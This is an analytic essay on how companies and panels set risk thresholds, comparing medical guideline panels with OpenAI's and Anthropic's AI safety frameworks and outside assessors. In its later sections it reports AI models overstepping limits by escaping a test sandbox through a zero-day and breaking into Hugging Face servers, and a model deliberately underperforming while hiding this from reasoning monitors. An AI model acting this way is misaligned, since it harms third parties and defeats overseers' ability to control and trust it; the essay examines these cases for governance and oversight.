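The usual argument for allowing members with ties is that experts are few and companies seek out the best ones. Moynihan and colleagues concede that senior specialists without ties may be harder to find, but point out that the US National Institutes of Health had already run panels with no such ties. At least two of the publications mentioned that members did not believe their ties had influenced them. They may well be right, but people are poor judges of their own bias. The shortage of experts is a good reason to ask specialists with ties for evidence, but a weaker reason to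 let them vote.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization faced a similar charge over its declaration on 11 June 2009 that a new strain of H1N1 influenza had become a pandemic. By then, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths. Some governments had standing contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration was worth a great deal of money to those companies.

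Until early May, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase a few weeks before the declaration, after a journalist asked about it. Critics accused WHO of loosening its definition so that a mild virus would qualify. WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal criteria, which depended on how far a virus had spread. It had revised those criteria that spring, but neither the new version nor the 2005 version required severe disease.

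In June 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for the makers of flu drugs. WHO had not published these interests. It had also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic, saying this would protect them from outside pressure.

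A review committee of outside experts, led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the advisers' names secret, for not measuring severity consistently and for responding poorly to the confusion about its definition of a pandemic. WHO set up the review itself, which is a reason for some caution, but the critics had shown only that people had ties to industry and that companies had profited.

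The declaration was not premature by WHO's formal criteria, because the virus had spread as far as they required. But governments had tied purchases suited to a severe pandemic to a trigger that measured only spread. WHO also made an innocent explanation harder to believe by changing its public description of a pandemic without notice, just before deciding whether to declare one. In 2012 researchers estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, with a plausible range from about 150,000 to 575,000. That is close to the toll of ordinary seasonal flu, although far more of the dead were under 65.

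### Alzheimer's disease without symptoms

Specialists disagree about whether someone with no symptoms can have Alzheimer's disease. In people with the disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain, often for many years before they have trouble remembering. Doctors can detect it with brain scans, spinal fluid samples and, more recently, blood tests.

In 2011 a panel proposed a "preclinical" stage of Alzheimer's disease for use in research. Moynihan and colleagues found that 26 of the panel's 46 members had industry ties, 14 of them to Eli Lilly, which was developing a drug against amyloid. In 2024 a group convened by the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, went further and defined the disease biologically, so that an abnormal result on any of certain tests is enough for a diagnosis. Several of the group's members worked for drug companies. The group advised against routinely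 testing people without symptoms, because no treatment had been approved for them.

Later that year, the International Working Group, another panel of specialists, recommended that doctors diagnose Alzheimer's only in people who have both symptoms and abnormal tests. It would describe most people with amyloid but no symptoms as at risk. Ron Brookmeyer and Nada Abdalla estimated in 2018 that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid but no other sign of the disease had about a 29 per cent chance of ever developing Alzheimer's dementia, compared with about 8 per cent for a 90-year-old woman. Under the biological definition, roughly 70 of every 100 of those 65-year-old women would have a disease that never gave them dementia.

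Supporters of the biological definition reply that doctors diagnose cancer and diabetes before patients feel ill, and that symptoms alone are a poor guide. When researchers scanned some of the patients in trials of Lilly's drug solanezumab, about a quarter of those with mild dementia lacked the amyloid the drug was meant to clear.

Companies that sell amyloid drugs and tests would gain from the wider definition, but members of the International Working Group have disclosed industry ties too, so ties alone don't explain the disagreement. The two groups mainly disagree about whether a diagnosis should describe what is happening in the brain or what is likely to happen to the patient. AI developers similarly have to choose whether a model crosses a threshold when it has a dangerous ability or only when harm is likely.

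### Why a developer may want a narrow definition

A drug company sells more when the definition of a disease widens, but an AI developer that declares its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards, may have to delay a release, and at the highest levels may have to stop development. The developer therefore usually has a financial incentive to define danger narrowly and declare it late. Medicine's widening definitions are a poor guide to which way AI thresholds will drift, but they are still useful evidence of how little outsiders can learn from a list of financial ties.

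The rule for when to act shows how large this bias could be. If needless safeguards cause a loss of 1 and a missed danger a loss of 19, a developer should act once the chance of danger reaches 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. But other people would bear most of the loss from an epidemic. A developer that bears the whole loss from needless safeguards but only a tenth of the loss from a missed danger will prefer to wait until the chance reaches 1/(1 + 1.9), or about 34 per cent, even if it reads every test correctly.

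Publicity, by contrast, gives developers a reason to declare a model dangerous, because a dangerous model also sounds powerful. If the attention were worth half the cost of the safeguards, the same developer would act at about 21 per cent. If it were worth more than the safeguards cost, the developer would gain by declaring every model dangerous. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse the model. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company may have been sincere, but the episode shows why people distrust a warning that also advertises the product. Publicity is probably a stronger motive for announcing a danger than for accepting costly restrictions because of it.

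Others also have a stake in where the line is drawn. A rival gains if a competitor declares a threshold crossed and slows down, and a large company may welcome strict rules that smaller ones can't afford. Investors lose money when a release is late, but they may also read a declaration as proof that the company is ahead. Groups that warn about AI attract attention and donations when a developer announces a danger, while industry groups have reason to play it down. A government wants warning of a disaster, but it may also want its country's companies to win and its agencies to use their models.

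A group's stake in the outcome is a reason to check its evidence, whichever way it is arguing, but it doesn't make the group wrong. AIDS campaigners had a stake in a wider definition, and they were right that the old one left out seriously ill patients.

### Money that depended on declaring AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, gave OpenAI a reason to declare early that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Under their original agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. TechRadar describes the clause as a vague provision that only OpenAI could invoke.

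The companies later tried to make the definition of AGI more precise. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that they had agreed to define it partly by whether OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it depends on prices and customers as well as ability, and it would come long after the ability did.

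In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified it. If that share were 20 per cent and OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, each year's delay would cost OpenAI $6 billion and earn Microsoft the same amount. Both companies had too much at stake to be good judges, so it made sense to appoint someone else, although the panel would still have had to decide what AGI meant.

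The two companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes this to mean the end of the AGI clause. The new agreement was a simpler remedy than a panel, because declaring AGI no longer changes what OpenAI owes. Developers can't fully copy this approach for safety thresholds, since a safety threshold is only useful if crossing it has consequences. But they can give the decision to people who don't bear the burden of those consequences.

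### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI kept the decision about thresholds for itself, and in April 2025 it changed which levels and risks they covered. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, including persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would keep only the High and Critical levels and would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

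OpenAI now tracks a danger under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, because a model that shifts public opinion does so gradually, and people can change their minds again. This reason concerns the danger itself rather than the burden of safeguards. OpenAI had also rated several models Medium for persuasion but none High, so it was not cancelling an obligation that already applied.

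The timing looks less good. In February 2025, OpenAI declined to offer the model behind its deep research tool to outside developers while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. Two months later, its framework no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI published the new criteria and the decision to drop persuasion together, so outsiders can't tell which came first.

Removing the lower levels changed less in practice, because the rules had already allowed OpenAI to release a model rated Medium. But the public could no longer watch ratings rise from Low to Medium as models got closer to High. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, into "research categories", where it was still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. That is honest if the science isn't ready, but it leaves those areas with no threshold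 for a model to cross.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that the risk has changed, and it must keep the overall risk from rising meaningfully and remain more protective than the rival.

The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards at one company do little good if attackers can use another company's model. This is partly right. Suppose a rival's safeguards let 40 per cent of attackers through and OpenAI's let 5 per cent through. If attackers try both models, and their chances with each are independent, 1 − (0.6 × 0.95), or 43 per cent, will get through at least one. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards to let 30 per cent through, it is still more protective than the rival, but the share rises to 1 − (0.6 × 0.7),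 or 58 per cent. The share would stay at 40 per cent in both cases only if everyone who got past OpenAI's safeguards could also get past the rival's. So the limit on overall risk matters much more than the requirement to stay more protective than the rival, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic has loosened the conditions under which it may relax its own restrictions. Its 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any leading developer that had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the danger, but it would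 have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The 2024 clause could apply before a rival had released anything, so Anthropic would have had to judge a model it couldn't test, and it would have gained from concluding that the rival was reckless. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry. This removes most of the need for an exception, because Anthropic can now fall short of those standards without first showing that a particular rival is dangerous. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, though only Anthropic would decide whether it was in the lead.

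### Conflict rules and outside assessors

Medicine has dealt with conflicts of interest mainly by restricting who sits on guideline panels. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that panels generally exclude people with conflicts. In 2011 it added that, where this was impossible, members with conflicts should be a minority and the chair should have none. Moynihan and colleagues found no sign that this had worked by 2012, when an average of 76 per cent of panel members had industry ties, compared with 74 per cent on earlier panels. This suggests that recommendations alone don't change much, though the study included only six publications from 2012 and some of those panels had probably begun work before the recommendations came out.

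OpenAI and Anthropic would fail these rules completely because their own leaders have the final say. In late 2026, both companies kept this arrangement but let outsiders observe.

The change followed an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the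 arrangements. The terms for the last two come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
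| Company's control over the report | No veto, but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what belongs in them | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | It can request redactions of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can reveal | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affected its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

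OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people who could act on them will see information withheld from the public. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

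Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also argued that talking with employees helps assessors find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before they discuss anything of substance, and few people would raise a concern about their employer on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

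The terms are still better than they were a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

### Who pays the assessors

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither existed yet.

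Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator can also depend on a developer for fees, future access or a job. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's researchers improve safety, looks much like contract work.

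METR announced in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but examiners get their power from the law and a bank can't ask them to leave.

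### What redaction leaves for everyone else

METR has at least been able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

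That is a legitimate concern, since helping rivals build dangerous models faster would defeat the purpose of the assessment. It is also a commercial reason for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. She doubts that evaluators are ready to "verify" much, because companies rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about risk and the science of measuring loss of control is still very new.

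*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense when assessors find that a model has crossed a threshold, because it would let the company release the model or reword the threshold before anyone outside knew.

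OpenAI's first assessments examine how models behave and whether the company's safeguards and monitoring work, not whether a model has reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership still make that determination without an outside check of this kind. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

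## OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's leaders had to decide several times whether a model had reached a cybersecurity threshold that the company had defined only in words. The current wording dates from April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the highest level, Critical. By September 2026 it had declared one model Critical, and several critics thought an earlier model had already reached that level.

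### Two conditions and several loose words

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" against "many hardened" critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is a working way to attack through a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second condition is that the model, given "only a high level desired goal", can plan a cyberattack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish, using "novel strategies".

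Read literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that could produce only the most damaging exploits. OpenAI presumably means exploits up to the most severe, but someone still has to decide which kinds a model must demonstrate. "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. "Hardened" systems have been strengthened against attack, but the degree varies, and the lower High level already covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so the boundary between High and Critical depends partly on the word "reasonably". "Novel" is less of a problem, because the framework gives operations that use new zero-days as an example.

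### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

People first argued over the wording of the High level. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's models had improved their scores on one hacking exercise from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High.

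At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, if it uses the model internally at large scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that safety experts accused OpenAI of not putting these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

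In the framework's table of capability levels, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column on risks, in a passage about models that get round sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring. The next column lists the required safeguards without that condition. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because the safeguards respond to that risk. But elsewhere, the framework includes lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, with test results to support it. If OpenAI is supposed to prove that a model lacks autonomy to show that its safeguards are sufficient, it is hard to see why merely asserting it would excuse the company from the safeguards requirement. The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence.

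### The models that attacked Hugging Face

On 9 July OpenAI classified its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. When OpenAI tried it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it did not produce a complete working exploit "under the conditions tested".

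Irregular, an outside security company, put Sol somewhat closer to the threshold. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. The model still had clear limitations against hardened targets, so whether it met the threshold depended heavily on how "hardened" was defined.

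Twelve days after classifying Sol, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The models escaped the test environment through a zero-day vulnerability, then used stolen credentials and zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that on "a plain reading" the models had reached Critical. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the classification but said it was conducting a review.

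The critics' case is strongest on the condition about whole attacks. Nobody guided the models step by step, and they inferred on their own that Hugging Face might hold what they were looking for. They used zero-days, which the framework gives as an example of what makes an attack novel. OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". The framework also lists OpenAI's infrastructure among the targets that make Critical models dangerous, and the models had broken through part of that infrastructure.

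It is harder to show that the models met the condition about exploits. Johnson himself was unsure whether the attack covered "all severity levels", which might require an exploit that gives access to the kernel, the core of an operating system. OpenAI later disclosed in a technical report that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained root control, the highest level of user access, on at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But an attacker can gain root control without a kernel exploit, for example with a stolen password. The systems of two companies also hardly count as "many". The definition also concerns what one model can do, but OpenAI's July account attributed the attack to a combination of models without separating their contributions.

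OpenAI could also argue that the systems weren't hardened, since the models got into them. This is somewhat plausible, because even careful companies leave weak points. But if every break-in is taken as proof that the target wasn't hardened, no model can ever reach the threshold. OpenAI would have to say what counts as hardened before it knows whether an attack has succeeded.

The incident also undermined OpenAI's February defence. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnson argued that they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

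### What OpenAI paused, and why

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

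The threshold accounts for only some of the pauses that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI later said that this pause, which covered some of Astra's training, followed the Hugging Face incident, so it would probably have stopped that work even if it had never defined a Critical level.

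Because of the doubt about Astra, OpenAI also suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended automated monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, partly because of the incident and Astra's abilities.

While its large run was paused, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at Critical only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company put new requirements in place, restarted the large run on 28 August, and declared Astra Critical four days later, by which time it could argue that it no longer had to halt.

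A company that prepares early should want this sequence. But OpenAI controlled both the date of the determination and the standard for ending the halt, so it could have arranged the same sequence with much weaker safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and the framework's detailed examples of safeguards covered only the High level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards at some length in September, but it had not published a Critical standard that outsiders could compare them with.

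### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September OpenAI determined that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives most of the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected this score was too high because the model might have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one.

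The company therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded much more often than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. The test was a useful check against declaring too early that the threshold had been reached.

Benchmarks of known flaws can't show whether a model meets a definition based on unknown flaws. OpenAI's specialists tested Astra more directly by giving it a goal and the source code of a widely used browser. They supervised it but were not allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours it had a working exploit, but the specialists found that the version they had given it lacked some standard protections. They then had it attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full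 control within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular never saw Astra break into a fully hardened target, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's specialists gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI withheld the names of the products it tested to protect systems that might still be vulnerable.

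OpenAI didn't say which condition of the definition Astra had met, how many systems count as "many", or whether the exploits covered all severity levels. Its plain-language summary described a model that can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording leaves out severity and is easier to satisfy than the formal definition. OpenAI seems to have interpreted the definition broadly, erring on the side of caution. Given the working exploits against a current browser and a hardened operating system, the determination doesn't look premature.

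OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. At launch, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. When tested with known types of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

However, OpenAI also relies on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what that reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, OpenAI's monitors usually failed to detect this. That makes it harder to trust a later finding that some other model has not reached a threshold. It doesn't weaken the finding that Astra is Critical, because a model that holds back will score too low rather than too high.

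### Did the threshold work?

In OpenAI's favour, a threshold written in words led the company to restrict work on a valuable model before it was sure the model had crossed it. OpenAI gathered better evidence, announced a result that invited scrutiny, and added safeguards that took time and computing power. It could easily have used the vague terms "many" or "all severity levels" as an excuse for inaction, but chose not to for Astra.

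The less favourable reading is that OpenAI applied the threshold to the next model after the previous one had arguably met it. The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about the three models.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unreleased July model | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploit of a hardened browser | Not under the conditions tested | No result in OpenAI's incident updates | Yes |
| Role in the Hugging Face attack | Took part | Took part | None |
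| Classification | High | None in the incident updates or the Astra determination | Critical |

On 7 August OpenAI repeated that Sol was High, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gave a revised version the same classification. The unreleased model's classification is less clear. On 28 July OpenAI described this model as a research prototype that was never meant for release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI promised that after its investigation it would conduct a review under the Preparedness Framework with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It did not report the outcome in its incident updates, its August announcements about Astra or its September determination.

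On 1 September OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had not publicly designated the prototype Critical by then. It may have assessed the prototype and found that it fell short, or it may not have made a determination. The framework covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier but leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI might have considered a research prototype out of scope. That would be a serious gap, because the Critical level is supposed to apply during development whether or not the company plans to release the model.

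Sol failed to produce a complete exploit of a hardened browser, and Astra succeeded. If the prototype also failed under comparable conditions, OpenAI could say that it applied one standard to all three models. But it acted on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical, and it is hard to see how it could have ruled out Critical in July for the prototype, which was more capable than Sol and had just helped break into another company.

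OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with Californian and European rules, makes this harder to explain. Its top cyber tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. The examples for that tier include "self-directed campaign orchestration" and sustained operations without human intervention, which describe the July attack fairly well. The framework also notes that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

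Deactivating the prototype probably removed most of the immediate danger, so a formal determination might have added little protection from that model. Outsiders would still have learned from it what the threshold meant, and OpenAI would have had to explain which safeguards other models with similar abilities needed.

OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion about the prototype, with the date and the reasons. If it still has the encrypted model, it could also test the prototype and Sol on the browser and operating system it used for Astra, with the same tools and number of hours, and let an outside assessor check the results. It would have to run these tests in a much more secure environment than the one the models escaped from in July. If that is too dangerous, it could publish the results of any tests it ran before the incident. Since OpenAI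 plans to rewrite the framework, it should classify the prototype under both the old and new wording.

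## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI that can do the work of AI researchers or greatly speed it up. Anthropic worries that such AI could improve AI so fast that the other dangers in its policy, including biological weapons, would develop very quickly. It has reworded the threshold four times since adding it in October 2024, while its models kept getting closer to it. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its definition of Critical unchanged while people argued over which models met it.

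### Five wordings in 21 months

| In force from | Main conditions for a crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" (growth in computing power and better algorithms combined) |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels with their own safeguards |
| February 2026 | Acceleration that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
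| April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, except that progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed significantly |

The threshold for entry-level research was the first that a model came near. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this anyway in a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, published the same day. It had promised such a report for every new frontier model clearly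 more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. A model slightly better than Opus 4.6 might have crossed that threshold while still being far from able to replace the entire research staff. The new policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and Anthropic promises to cover that risk in its Risk Reports. The public therefore lost a warning about research ability but kept the sabotage analysis it would have triggered.

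In April Anthropic changed the wording again, after readers pointed out that February's phrase could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The company said it had always meant the pace of progress, and that the update did not significantly change the substance. But the update also changed the baseline from progress between 2018 and 2024, which is documented, to the progress Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, which nobody can observe.

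### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. Suppose in an ordinary year the computing power used for training grows threefold, and better algorithms make it three times as effective. Together they give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means making two such years of progress in one, so the effective scaleup for that year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

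Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Researchers improve algorithms, but they don't make the supply of computing power grow faster. If that supply still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to fit three ordinary years of algorithmic progress into one.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and experiments matter equally. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, algorithmic progress speeds up only with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4. The yearly effective scaleup would then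 be about 14, and AI progress as a whole would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes four to nine times as much labour at first, and perhaps ten times as much after several months, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. The estimate is very uncertain. By comparison, Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make their work about 12 times faster.

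The difference between progress and productivity may already have affected a real determination. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had met a threshold for doubled productivity by mid-2026.

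The April update therefore ruled out a reading under which Anthropic might soon have crossed the threshold. The correction was still fair, because February's phrase referred to "AI progress" and Anthropic clarified it just after the second quarter began.

### What the July revision excluded

The revision of 8 July made two changes. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The revision also replaced the April requirement that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" with a requirement that this "seems likely".

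The invented cases below show the effect of adding the historical comparison. The fastest earlier pace is 1, and all the cases meet the threshold's other conditions.

| Observed pace | Pace expected without AI | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 2.2 | 1.5 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 2.2 | 1.0 | Crossed | Crossed |

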